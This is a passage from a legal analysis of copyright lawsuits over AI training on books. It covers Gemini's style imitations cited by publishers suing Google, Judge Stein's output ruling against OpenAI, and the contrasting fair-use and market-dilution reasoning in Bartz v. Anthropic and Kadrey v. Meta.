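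The first example involves Becky Lomax, who has written travel guides to Yellowstone and Glacier national parks for Hachette's Moon series, but nothing on Watkins Glen, a state park in New York. The plaintiffs asked Gemini for a "Lomax/Moon-inspired introduction" to a guide to that park. Gemini's text calls the gorge a "misty masterpiece", compares the summer crowds to a queue at a theme park, and advises readers to arrive at dawn, before the tour buses. The plaintiffs say the text convincingly imitates Lomax's insider's voice, nature writing, conservationist tone and way of organising practical advice.

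Every item on that list is a matter of style or method. Nobody owns the facts in the text, such as the 19 waterfalls and the 800 stone steps. Lomax has no book on Watkins Glen for a court to compare with the introduction, and the plaintiffs quote no passage from her other guides. Unless Gemini copied sentences from those guides, an infringement claim over this text would almost certainly fail. The situation closely resembles Buccafusco's example of Leo, except that the subject is a gorge instead of a hometown.

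The plaintiffs seem to know this, since they list the example under flooding the market rather than under knockoffs. It is an odd choice even there. They say the text competes with existing travel guides and would also compete with any book about the park that Lomax might write. But the fourth factor concerns the market for the copyrighted work, and an unwritten book has no copyright. An existing Hachette guide to the same region would have been a better example.

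The second imitation, the sequel to *Presumed Innocent*, uses Turow's characters Rusty Sabich, Sandy Stern and Tommy Molto and his fictional Kindle County. The printed excerpt begins four years after the trial in Turow's novel. Sabich is now a judge who reflects that his robe is "fundamentally dishonest" because it hides the man inside it.

This output would be hard to defend under *Anderson* and the Salinger case. Nobody owns the idea of a prosecutor on trial for murder, but Sabich is a much more specific character. He is accused of killing his mistress, Carolyn Polhemus, and he hides the fact that his wife did it. The excerpt depends on this history and names the people involved. Turow also writes sequels himself. In *Innocent*, Sabich is a senior judge, so the machine-written sequel repeats material Turow has already sold.

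The plaintiffs add that the output echoes Turow's writing style, but they hardly need this point. If Gemini had written the same gloomy, first-person prose about a different prosecutor, crime and county, the voice would be just as close to Turow's, but he would probably have no claim. If the sequel infringes, it is because it copies Turow's characters and setting.

The third imitation comes from a published book. Its author had released three books in three months and had accidentally left an AI prompt in the text. The prompt was a request to rewrite a passage "to align more with" the work of another author, whom it named. The plaintiffs do not identify either writer or the AI system, so the example does not show that anyone used Gemini this way.

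The prompt is still valuable evidence because no lawyer wrote it. A working author wanted to sound more like a competitor, asked an AI tool for help and put the result on sale. Whether that infringed copyright depends on the finished passage, not on what the author asked for. If the tool only made the sentences shorter and the mood darker, it imitated only style, and the author named in the prompt would have no copyright claim. If it borrowed phrases or scenes, the answer might be different, but a judge would have to compare the passage with a particular book.

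### What Judge Stein decided about outputs

Unlike the publishers suing Google, the authors suing OpenAI allege that the outputs themselves infringe. Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss that claim on 27 October 2025. The ruling was new for books. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?* notes that neither *Kadrey* nor *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the other 2025 ruling on training with books, had involved any allegedly infringing output.

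OpenAI had made several arguments for dismissing the claim. Banner Witcoff's *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss* reports that at a hearing on 8 October, its lawyers argued that the authors' allegations were about copying books from the internet, not about what ChatGPT writes. They also objected that the authors had attached no outputs to their complaint. Stein read the outputs that the authors had filed when they opposed the motion, and Loeb & Loeb report that he treated them as part of the complaint.

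Stein then had to choose a test for substantial similarity. Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY* describes two. Under the ordinary observer test, two works are substantially similar if an average reader would overlook their differences and conclude that one came from the other. The "more discerning observer" test is stricter because the judge first sets aside everything in the original that copyright does not protect. Stein used the stricter test and added in a footnote that the ordinary observer test would have led him to the same result.

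The most useful part of the ruling for the case against Google is how the judge sorted the contents of a novel. According to IPWatchdog, he treated characters, plot and setting as protected, and abstract ideas, stock themes, stock characters and *scènes à faire* as unprotected. *Scènes à faire* are incidents that any story of a given kind would contain, such as the locked room in a certain sort of mystery. Style appears on neither list. In finding that a jury could side with George R.R. Martin over the summary of *A Game of Thrones*, the judge relied on the summary's use of Martin's "setting, plot, and characters".

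His remark about the novel's tone and feel came closest to addressing style, but he did not suggest that tone would be enough without the plot, characters and themes that conveyed it.

This reasoning favours Turow. If an outline of an unauthorised *Game of Thrones* sequel can be similar enough to infringe, then 23,000 words of finished narrative about Rusty Sabich should be too. It does not help Lomax, because her imitator used none of her plots, characters or settings.

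Stein has not yet returned to the question. In September 2026 both sides asked him for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial based on facts that nobody can seriously dispute. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reported on 11 November that he had not yet taken up the motions and had just allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs advising him on them.

In its motion, OpenAI no longer relies only on denying that the outputs are similar. It argues that even if some summaries and sequel outlines infringe, nobody would accept them in place of a novel, and that there is no evidence that any author has lost a sale because of the outlines. It also notes that Martin's own website links to sites with chapter-by-chapter summaries of some of his books. The argument is fair for a short outline, but it would be harder to make about a complete sequel, since a reader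 who wants more Rusty Sabich could read it.

### The plaintiffs' way around the rule

OpenAI argues that an output can infringe copyright without causing harm. The publishers use the same distinction between infringement and harm for the opposite purpose, to suggest that an output may cause harm without infringing.

The plaintiffs' theory begins with the copying during training. Google allegedly copied entire books, including every protected sentence, so the plaintiffs do not need to rely on style to show that it took expression. Google must then defend the copying as fair use, and the fourth factor is "the effect of the use" on the market for the work. Those words do not require the effect to come from an infringing output. On this view, the Watkins Glen introduction is evidence of what copying Lomax's books enabled Google to do, whether or not the introduction itself infringes any copyright.

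Suppose a company photocopies a rival's textbook for its own staff, who study the copies and then write a new textbook that borrows no sentences, examples or arrangement. The photocopies may be unlawful even though the new textbook is lawful. A judge deciding whether the copying was fair might well consider it relevant that the company made the copies to compete with the original book.

The authors in the OpenAI litigation also use imitation to argue against fair use. The Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) raises it under the first factor as well as the fourth. It quotes a footnote in which Chhabria accepted that the purpose of training would count against a developer who designed a model "to create works that competed with the originals without being substantially similar". Chhabria also said that style is not copyrightable. The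 two statements are consistent because the rule about style decides whether an imitation infringes, while the footnote concerns the developer's purpose in copying the books.

Unlike the publishers suing Google, they also have evidence of the defendant's purpose. The head of OpenAI's work on writing quality said that its models "had such a good understanding of writing style", and wrote on social media that his "research mission" was to have them write the last two books of Martin's series.

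The Class Plaintiffs go further, arguing that training directly exploits protected expression because the model encodes an author's syntax, word choice and turns of phrase. OpenAI replies that copyright does not protect such patterns. It cites the Second Circuit's *Google Books* ruling, which included syntactic patterns and "literary style" in the information that researchers could extract from scanned books without infringing the authors' rights.

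OpenAI has the stronger argument about style. A sentence by Turow is expression, but his liking for long sentences is a fact about him, and a scholar could publish statistics on it. The Class Plaintiffs are right only where a model has retained an author's sentences as well as the habits behind them. The near-verbatim textbook pages show that this happens, but the complaint is then about memorised text, and the argument from style adds nothing to it.

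### Should a harm from style count?

Google will probably answer this theory as OpenAI does in its motion, by arguing that if copyright does not protect style, then sales lost to an imitation of style are not losses that copyright law exists to prevent. OpenAI quotes a well-known treatise, *Patry on Copyright*. Patry writes that copying a work's overall style may reduce its sales, but that courts should ignore those losses because "the harm must be caused by the use of expression".

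The plaintiffs could accept Patry's sentence but dispute its consequences, arguing that Google used the books' expression when it copied them and that this use led to the imitations. Patry may have been thinking of an imitator who takes only style, whereas Google allegedly copied the whole books.

*Google Books* makes this reply harder to defend. Google had also copied whole books, including their expression. The Second Circuit recognised that a reader who found a historical date in a snippet might no longer need to buy the book, but it gave that loss no real weight because copyright does not protect facts. Google's initial copying of expression did not change this. OpenAI wants the same treatment for competing books that contain none of the authors' expression, and its argument fits style well. In *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), the same court said that courts should consider the market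 effect of using the plaintiff's expression, not the effect of the defendant's work as a whole.

*Google Books* differs from this case because it concerned occasional sales lost to a search tool that wrote nothing, and a reader can find a fact such as a date in many places. According to Sag, two decades of cases protect copying that does not communicate the author's expression to a new audience, but only "in the absence of a significant countervailing market harm". The plaintiffs will argue that a machine able to imitate any author on request is such a harm. The precedents favour Google on style alone, but there is a wider dispute, which does not depend on style, about whether competition from lawful books can ever count as such a harm.

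The plaintiffs would still have to show that copying the books caused the imitation, even if a judge agreed with them about the law. Gemini may have learned Lomax's voice from her Moon guides, but it may also have learned it from articles, free samples and reviews, or may have learned only how travel writers tend to sound. The introduction to Watkins Glen reads like many travel guides. Google could help answer the question by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes Lomax's books, then asking readers which one sounds more like her. The plaintiffs cannot run that test because they do not have the models or the data.

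### Would trademark or publicity law work better?

Both protect an author's name much better than copyright does, but neither protects the author's style. Trademark law forbids sellers to mislead buyers about who produced or endorsed a product, and Buccafusco leaves such cases to trademark law. Gemini headed its text "Moon Guide: Watkins Glen State Park", and anyone who sold a book under that title would risk a lawsuit from Hachette, whatever the style of the prose. The plaintiffs' worry that readers will mistake the low-quality Turow sequel for a sample of his real work also fits trademark law better than copyright.

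Publicity law lets people object when a business exploits their identity. New York's statute for living people covers the use of a person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade. "Voice" means the sound of a person speaking or singing, so the statute would not cover the way Lomax describes a waterfall. The right also belongs to the individual, which makes it a poor fit for a lawsuit led by publishers.

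An imitator can avoid most of the risk under both laws by leaving the author's name off the book. The writer who asked an AI to match a competitor's work published that competitor's name only by mistake.

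## What did the 2025 Anthropic and Meta rulings decide about competing books?

The publishers need a court to accept that lawful machine-written books can do the kind of harm that counts against fair use. Two judges of the federal trial court for Northern California considered that question in June 2025, in authors' lawsuits against the AI developers Anthropic and Meta. Both ruled that training a language model on the authors' books was fair use, but they disagreed about competition from lawful machine-written books. Judge William Alsup thought it was legally irrelevant. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that it would often be enough to defeat fair use, and that the authors in his case had lost because they offered almost no evidence of it.

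### The books Anthropic copied

The plaintiffs in *Bartz v. Anthropic* were the novelist Andrea Bartz, the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, and two companies that Bartz and Johnson had set up to market their work. They sued over nine books, including Graeber's *The Good Nurse* and Johnson's *The Feather Thief*.

According to Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Anthropic acquired books in two ways. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections. It later grew wary of training on pirated books, though it kept them, and in 2024 it began buying millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put all these files into a central library that it meant to keep "forever", and trained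 the models behind its chatbot, Claude, on selected parts of it.

The authors argued that the models underlying Claude had memorised their books almost word for word, and Alsup accepted this for the purposes of his ruling. But Anthropic had placed filtering software between the models and the public, and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user. Alsup wrote that they would have a different case if it had.

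### Fair training and an unfair library

Alsup divided the copying into three uses and weighed the four factors separately for each.

| Factor | Training the models | Scanning purchased books | Keeping a pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| 2. Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| 3. Amount copied | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
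| 4. Market effect | For fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

Alsup called the purpose of training transformative, "spectacularly so", because Anthropic used the books to build a system that writes new text. He distinguished a Delaware ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on material from a competing search service. He noted that Ross's tool only found existing court opinions and wrote nothing new. The Delaware ruling has more authority now because the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, upheld it in September 2026, according to Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

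The second factor favoured the authors because their books were full of original expression. On the third factor, they argued that Anthropic could have trained on other books or paid people to write good examples. Alsup thought this was one of their better arguments, but he required only that the copying be reasonably necessary. He found that it was, because a model needs billions of words and none of the authors' text had reached the public.

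Scanning the purchased books was fair use for the narrower reason that Anthropic had paid for each print copy and replaced it with one digital copy, which took up less space and was easier to search.

Alsup found that every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic had kept books even after deciding never to train on them, so it could not justify the whole library as training material. Each pirated copy also replaced one that Anthropic could have bought. Alsup doubted that any company could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it was on sale, even if the company used the copy for training and then deleted it immediately. But he did not need to decide that question, and he ordered a trial over the pirated library.

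### Style in the Anthropic ruling

The authors also argued that Anthropic had trained its models to absorb the creative elements of their books. Alsup replied that Claude had not given the public any one author's "identifiable expressive style", and he only assumed for the sake of argument that copyright could protect such a style. He said Claude had produced grammar, composition and style distilled from thousands of works. He compared this with a person who memorises the modern classics and then writes in a blend of their styles, which he said would not be infringement.

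This reasoning covers a chatbot that blends the styles of many writers. The authors had no evidence of Claude imitating a particular writer, so Alsup did not decide how to treat a chatbot that did so on request. He probably would not have objected, since he readily included stylistic technique among the things that readers may take from a book.

### The schoolchildren comparison

The authors argued that training would lead to a flood of competing works, such as other accounts of the same events and other compelling stories. The facts were quite favourable to them. Alsup found that Anthropic valued books like theirs because its customers wanted Claude to write as compellingly as the authors did. He also accepted that Claude could help weaker writers produce equally good books in the same categories.

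Alsup assumed that training would lead to a flood of competing books and held that this made no difference. The authors might as well complain, he wrote, that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". Some children grow up to take readers from the authors whose books taught them to write, and no one thinks copyright should compensate those authors. Alsup saw the harm from training a model as the same kind of harm, because the Copyright Act exists to encourage original writing, not to shield authors from competition.

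Alsup assumed that AI training would lead to many competing books and still rejected the market dilution argument on legal grounds, so better evidence of lost sales would not have changed the result. A judge who follows him will reject the argument no matter how many lost sales an author can prove.

The reasoning for this important conclusion takes up only one paragraph of a 32-page order and cites only one case, *Sega v. Accolade*, from 1992. Accolade had copied Sega's code to find out how to make games that would run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, thought this was probably fair use, although Accolade's games would compete with Sega's.

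The comparison also leaves out copying. A child who reads a library book makes no copy, so the child needs no defence and nobody has to ask about market effects. The fourth factor applies to Anthropic because it did copy the books, each so many times during training that it told the court it could not practicably estimate the number. That factor is meant to test whether a use is harmless, so Alsup would be assuming the answer if he replied that a fair use should be treated as being as harmless as reading.

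The authors had themselves argued that training a model was like training a person to read and write, and that they should therefore be able to forbid it. Alsup replied that charging people each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable".

### The $1.5 billion settlement

Before the trial over the library, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 pirated books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who had taken over the case, approved the deal on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

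The settlement sets no precedent on substitution because it is an agreement between the parties, and the trial it replaced would have concerned Anthropic's pirated library, not competition from Claude. The authors and publishers in the class gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying but kept any claims over Claude's outputs. Several people have appealed against the settlement's approval. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes their complaints about lawyers' fees, the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. None of these gives the Ninth Circuit an obvious reason to consider Judge Alsup's comparison between training Claude and teaching schoolchildren to write.

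### The books Meta copied

The thirteen plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* were mostly famous novelists, including Pulitzer Prize winners Junot Díaz and Andrew Sean Greer. The others included comedian Sarah Silverman, who had written a memoir, and Rachel Louise Snyder, author of a book on domestic violence. According to Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books from pirate collections and used them to train its Llama models.

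Meta had first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. But the company found that individual authors usually held the rights to license books for AI training, and some publishers ignored its messages. After the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, the company used the pirated books instead.

Meta did not dispute that it had copied the books, so the two sides argued over fair use. Chhabria's views on the first three factors were close to Alsup's views on training. He found Meta's purpose highly transformative, because people read novels for entertainment or education but use Llama to edit emails, translate passages or write code. He thought it reasonable to copy whole books, since a model learns more from a whole book than from part of one. Unlike Alsup, he treated the downloads as a step towards training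 rather than a separate use, so the piracy did not defeat Meta's defence.

The second factor favoured the authors. Meta argued that it had extracted only statistics about word order, frequency, grammar and syntax. Chhabria replied that choosing words and putting them in order is how people express ideas. He distinguished *Google Books* because Google's search tool would have worked equally well on books full of gibberish, while Llama needed good prose to learn from. He gave the factor little weight, as courts usually do.

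Chhabria found that Llama's ability to mimic the authors' style did not make Meta's purpose less transformative, because copyright does not protect style. He also saw no sign that Meta had built Llama to produce books that would compete with the authors' own.

### Regurgitation

Chhabria then considered three theories of harm under the fourth factor. The first was that outputs that repeat a book, or come very close to it, could directly substitute for it.

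The evidence was against the authors. Meta had given Llama extra training to stop it from repeating copyrighted text. Even with prompts designed to defeat that training, Meta's expert could not get more than 50 words and punctuation marks (two or three sentences) from any of the plaintiffs' books. The authors' own expert reached 50 in 60% of her tests, using the version of Llama most prone to repetition. In *Google Books*, by comparison, users could piece together as much as 16% of a book from snippets, and the Second Circuit found no significant harm.

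Chhabria did not treat 16% as a safe limit. The snippets in *Google Books* were mostly scattered, and he repeated the Second Circuit's warning that a continuous block of that size would be a very different matter. The theory failed because Llama could not repeat enough text, so plaintiffs can still use it against a model that repeats more.

### Lost licence fees

The authors relied mainly on the second theory, that Meta had damaged the market for licensing books to AI developers by taking theirs without paying. The two sides argued at length over whether such a market existed or would develop.

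Chhabria held that lost licensing fees did not matter. He agreed that the argument for counting them is circular, and he followed earlier rulings that disregard such fees when the use is transformative.

Alsup had reached the same result. Anthropic argued that the cost of negotiating with so many authors would prevent a market from developing. He assumed that one could develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle the authors to profit from it.

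The two judges disagreed sharply about competition, but both declined to count lost licensing fees as market harm. That agreement depends on their finding, under the first fair use factor, that training was transformative. Alsup distinguished earlier cases in which lost fees had counted, including one in which Texaco researchers photocopied journal articles for their own files. He reasoned that the owners in those cases had lost income from a use that copyright reserved to them. A judge who found training less transformative could count the lost fees as those earlier cases did.

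Chhabria also thought that a ruling against AI developers would probably lead to licensing. Meta warned that such a ruling would stop the development of language models. He called this "nonsense", because a developer that loses on fair use can usually carry on if it pays. He predicted that publishers would gather the necessary rights from their authors and negotiate in bulk. So in his view, the lack of a licence fee cannot show that the copying was unfair, but if the copying is unfair for another reason, the developer will probably end up paying for a licence.

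### Market dilution

Chhabria called the third theory, market dilution, "potentially winning". If machine-written books take sales and attention from human-written ones, authors earn less and have less reason to write, which is the harm copyright exists to prevent.

Meta argued that the outputs' effect on the market could count only if the outputs themselves infringed. Chhabria disagreed. The Supreme Court has said that the only relevant harm is substitution, and in his view indirect substitution counted, as when a reader buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one. He contrasted this with a damning review, which may destroy demand for a book but gives readers nothing to read in its place.

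Meta next cited *Sega*, as Alsup had, to argue that if Accolade could copy code to make competing games, Meta should not be liable for competing books. Chhabria distinguished the case by what each company gained from the copying. Accolade wanted the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect, and its games did not benefit from Sega's creative work. Llama, however, writes better because it learned from the authors' expression. *Sega* would have been much harder to distinguish if Chhabria had accepted, under the second factor, that Meta took only statistics.

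Meta also pointed out that no court had ever ruled against fair use on this ground. Chhabria thought this was because earlier cases usually involved either one new work, which could take few sales from the original unless it was close to a copy, or a digital tool that at most showed people parts of existing works. A language model, by contrast, can generate millions of new works. His explanation is plausible, but he acknowledged that no previous case answered the question.

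Chhabria limited the theory, writing that the present market should be compared with one in which developers trained their models without copyrighted books. If machine-written mysteries reduce an author's sales by 1,000 a year, and mysteries from a model trained only on older, public-domain books would have reduced them by 700, only the other 300 lost sales result from the copying. Chhabria expected the difference to be considerable because there was evidence that training on books makes models more creative and better at long texts, but nobody had measured the difference.

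### Which authors have most to lose

Chhabria thought dilution would affect some books much more than others, depending mainly on the author's fame and the type of book.

Chhabria wrote that readers who want Agatha Christie will still buy her books, but large numbers of machine-written mysteries might keep the next Christie from being noticed. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson is probably safe from such competition, while less well-known biographies of Johnson are not. Chhabria added that famous authors do not have weaker copyrights, but that their books sell in a different market.

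He expected the most damage to writing that people read mainly for information. Someone who buys a gardening guide or reads a news article wants clear, accurate facts and may not care who assembled them. Readers of novels look for tone, plot, characters and writing style, which depend more on the author, and they may also object more to a book written by a machine. He still thought the typical romance or spy novel could lose much of its market. He was less sure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

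Llama's mimicry of style did not count against Meta under the first factor. But readers choose fiction partly for its style, so a model that writes in an appealing style can presumably take more of them away. Chhabria did not discuss whether imitating one named author would make dilution worse. It seems likely that it would, and his confidence that well-known authors are safe may depend on machines being unable to imitate them well.

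None of these predictions is based on sales figures. They are a judge's common-sense guesses about readers, and some of them conflict. Chhabria himself wrote that courts cannot decide cases on "general understandings".

His account also suggests that the thirteen plaintiffs were the wrong people to make this argument, because most were famous and most wrote fiction. The theory would have fitted a little-known author of gardening books much better.

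### Why the thirteen authors lost

The authors never mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books. The authors replied mainly that this was irrelevant because their case rested on regurgitation and licence fees. They did briefly cite a report by one of their experts, who mentioned articles about AI-written books flooding Amazon.

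Chhabria said that the report left several questions unanswered. He asked whether Llama could write such books or whether people had used other models, and whether the books on Amazon competed with Silverman's memoir or Snyder's study of domestic violence. He also asked how many sales those books took, and how much of that harm would have occurred even if Meta had not trained on copyrighted books.

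Fair use is a defence that Meta had the burden of proving, so it may seem unfair that the authors had to answer these questions. Chhabria acknowledged the difficulty, but held that once a defendant offers evidence that it has done no harm, the plaintiff must reply with some evidence, not just speculation.

The authors asked Chhabria to infer the harm instead, as the Second Circuit had done in 2024 in *Hachette v. Internet Archive*. The Internet Archive had let people download identical copies of books for free, so the court only had to infer that some of those people would otherwise have paid. Chhabria said the case against Meta required several more inferences. He would have to assume that Llama could write competing books, that people would use it to do so, that readers would buy those books instead of human-written ones, and that the plaintiffs' books would be among those that lost sales.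 He would also have to assume that training on copyrighted books had made Llama meaningfully better at writing competing books.

Meta's evidence was not strong, because it covered only a short period after the release of Llama 3, and Chhabria accepted that it did not rule out future harm. Meta won because the plaintiffs offered no evidence to counter it. Chhabria admitted that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality", and said that any evidence of dilution that a jury could have relied on would have been enough for a trial.

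The U.S. Copyright Office's official summary of the case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, lists the outcome as "Fair use found", which is accurate for these thirteen authors but easy to misread. Chhabria wrote that his ruling established only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and failed to support the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful.

### Chhabria's reply to Alsup

Chhabria criticised Alsup's order by name. He said that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. He called Alsup's comparison "inapt" and accused him of using it to dismiss the most important of the four factors.

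He has a point about scale. Schools have taught every professional author to write, but each author still has to spend months or years on a book. That limits how many new books can compete with old ones, and a language model largely removes the limit.

Scale alone cannot settle the disagreement, however. Alsup argued that competition from lawful books is the wrong kind of harm, and if he is right, the amount does not matter. Chhabria therefore also needs his answer to *Sega*, that this competition counts because the model learned from the authors' expression. That answer distinguishes Llama from Accolade's games, but schoolchildren learn from the authors' expression too, so he still needs scale to distinguish Llama from a classroom. Each step is reasonable, but no earlier court had combined them.

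Scale also helps Meta elsewhere in Chhabria's opinion. Under the first factor, he rejected the suggestion that training a model is like giving a book to a student, partly because anyone can use the finished tool. Meta's copying could therefore "exponentially multiply creative expression" in a way that teaching individuals does not. Under the fourth factor, he treated the same abundance of new writing as a threat to authors. The two views are consistent, since many new books can benefit readers while harming existing authors. But a judge has to weigh the benefit against the harm, and Chhabria said little about how to do that when both are large, though he did suggest that a non-profit model for medical research might be fair use despite some market dilution.

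The law journal article *Training on Trial* (2026) contrasts the two judges on both market harm and piracy. Alsup was harder than Chhabria on developers who download pirated books, but easier on developers whose models compete with authors. An author with strong evidence of dilution but none of piracy would much rather appear before Chhabria.

### What the rulings leave open

Both rulings are limited. Alsup did not decide what happens when infringing outputs reach the public, or whether Anthropic could use its library copies for purposes other than training. Chhabria's ruling affects only thirteen authors, because he decided Meta's motion before anyone had asked him to certify a class. His support for dilution was also unnecessary to the result, since the authors lost for lack of evidence and would have lost if he had rejected dilution entirely. Such remarks are called dicta, and later courts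 may find them persuasive but need not follow them. Alsup's rejection of dilution, by contrast, was one of the reasons Anthropic won on training.

Each ruling binds the parties to its case but not other judges, even those on the same court. Chhabria disagreed with the Anthropic ruling on dilution within two days. Only an appeals court can settle the question for the trial courts below it, and the Ninth Circuit has not yet ruled on either judge's view.

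It may not do so for some time. In 2026 the *Kadrey* authors asked Chhabria to let them appeal early, but only over Meta's downloading of pirated books. They did not seek to appeal his finding on dilution (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit*, 2026). Chhabria refused in July. In his order (reprinted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), he concedes that Alsup's opinion "makes a good point" about the downloads, and predicts that a final judgment in at least one of the Meta cases will soon let the Ninth Circuit consider all the training issues together.

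The *Kadrey* authors still have a claim that Meta distributed their books to other people while downloading them. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026) lists the hearing on that claim for 25 February 2027. On 28 October 2026 Chhabria took over three later suits against Meta by other authors, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026). His 2025 ruling does not bind those authors, so they can present the sales evidence that the thirteen *Kadrey* authors left out.

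## How does the publishers' theory hold up under the two rulings?

The publishers and Google each need part of both rulings from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The publishers need Judge Chhabria's view that competition from machine-written books could defeat fair use, even if those books are lawful. They also need Judge Alsup's approach to how Google acquired its books, because he judged Anthropic's library separately from its training. Google needs Alsup's view on competing books and Chhabria's on acquisition. Neither ruling binds another judge, so whoever decides the Google case may accept part of each.

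The main allegations would probably fare as follows.

| Allegation | Under *Bartz* | Under *Kadrey* | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim text | Could matter, because Alsup relied on its absence | Direct substitution, if there is enough of it | How much Gemini reproduces, and how often |
| Close retellings and sequels | Could matter if they infringe | Direct substitution if they infringe | Whether readers accept them in place of the books |
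| Imitations of style | Little weight | Lawful, but may add to dilution | Whether they cost authors any sales |
| A flood of new books | No weight | Potentially decisive | Lost sales, and how many result from the copying |
| Lost licence fees | Rejected | Rejected | Whether another judge would find training less transformative |
| Files from Google's book services (Count I) | Unclear | Depends on whether training is fair | What Google kept, and for what purpose |
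| Scraped web pages (Count II) | Depends on whether the piracy was incidental | Depends on whether training is fair | Which books Google took, and from where |

### Where the publishers follow Chhabria

Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs open their allegations about flooding the market by quoting Chhabria's remark that language models can generate "literally millions of secondary works". They don't mention that Meta won the case, or that the remark was unnecessary to the result. Neither omission is unusual in a complaint, but Google will point out both.

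Pleading dilution at all helps the publishers more, since the *Kadrey* plaintiffs left it out of their complaint. When they later offered a few pages of evidence, Chhabria said it left four questions open, some of which the publishers can already answer.

He first asked whether Meta's own model could write books, since a developer might configure a model never to produce anything that long. The publishers have a good answer for Gemini, which wrote a sequel to *Presumed Innocent* of nearly 23,000 words, about a quarter of the length of an ordinary novel. They say it can also write a 100-page mystery.

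He also asked whether the machine-written books on sale competed with the plaintiffs' books in particular. The publishers describe how the markets for general books, textbooks and journals work, which is more than the *Kadrey* authors did. But the publishers' best evidence that machine-written books are flooding the market is a study of self-help books about success, and none of their 17 sample titles is a self-help book.

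On his third question, how many sales the competition takes, they have no figures.

The fourth was how much worse off the authors are than they would be if developers could not copy their books. Here the publishers have Google's own documents, which say that models trained only on public-domain books scored lower on several benchmarks. This is a promising start, but a benchmark may test reasoning or reading comprehension, and a model can improve at both without getting better at writing mysteries.

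The publishers also quote Alsup, without naming his case, for his finding that Anthropic prized books with "good writing". The quotation helps them more under Chhabria's reasoning than under Alsup's. Alsup accepted that Anthropic wanted the authors' expression and still found the training fair. Chhabria reasoned that a model's competition is not legitimate because the model benefits from good writing.

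Evidence that Google "purpose-built" Gemini to produce substitutes would help the publishers on the first factor, but perhaps not decisively. Chhabria thought training even such a model would probably be somewhat transformative.

### Which books fit the theory best?

Chhabria expected dilution to do the most damage to books that people read for information. The sample titles in the complaint include thrillers, a barbering textbook, a guide to Glacier National Park and articles on liver disease, so his reasoning applies to some of them more than others.

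The publishers' theory is strongest for travel guides and study aids. A travel guide is much like the gardening book in the judge's example, because many buyers want reliable facts and don't mind who collected them. But Hachette describes its Moon guides as "notes from a trusted friend", which suggests that some readers do care who is giving the advice. A student who buys a solutions manual probably doesn't care who wrote it.

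Textbooks are better protected from market substitution than their supplements are. The publishers explain that once an instructor adopts a textbook, students in the course typically buy it. A thousand machine-written calculus textbooks would not change that unless instructors began to adopt them.

Journal articles are similarly protected from substitution. Universities and companies buy access to whole collections, and a researcher who cites a clinical trial needs the trial itself, which a chatbot cannot conduct. Gemini might satisfy someone who only wants the result, but copyright does not protect the result.

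Turow is an awkward plaintiff for this theory because he has sold more than 40 million books, and Chhabria thought that authors whom readers seek out by name were unlikely to be harmed much. A little-known thriller writer would be a better plaintiff. Famous books are more useful, however, for showing near-verbatim copying, because a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data.

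A further difficulty is that Google's copying may matter least for the books that face the most competition from Gemini. A model could learn the trails of Glacier National Park from websites, without training on a guidebook. If so, Gemini would compete with the guidebook almost as well even if Google had never copied it, and Chhabria would count only the additional competition that the copying caused. Training on books probably does a great deal to help a model sustain a long story, but novels may face less competition because their readers are more likely to care who wrote them.

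### Where the publishers answer Alsup

Alsup repeatedly noted that the authors suing Anthropic did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user. The publishers do allege this about Gemini, and the 220 words from Mankiw's textbook are their best example.

The absence of infringing output helped Anthropic on three of the four fair use factors. Under the first, Alsup wrote that its models had not reproduced any work's creative elements to the public. Under the third, he found it "especially reasonable" to copy whole books because readers could not get them through Claude. Under the fourth, he relied on the authors' concession that Claude had given the public neither copies nor infringing knockoffs. He also compared Anthropic's filters to the limits Google once placed on snippets in Google Books. The publishers' complaint about missing guardrails therefore matters more under his ruling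 than it might seem.

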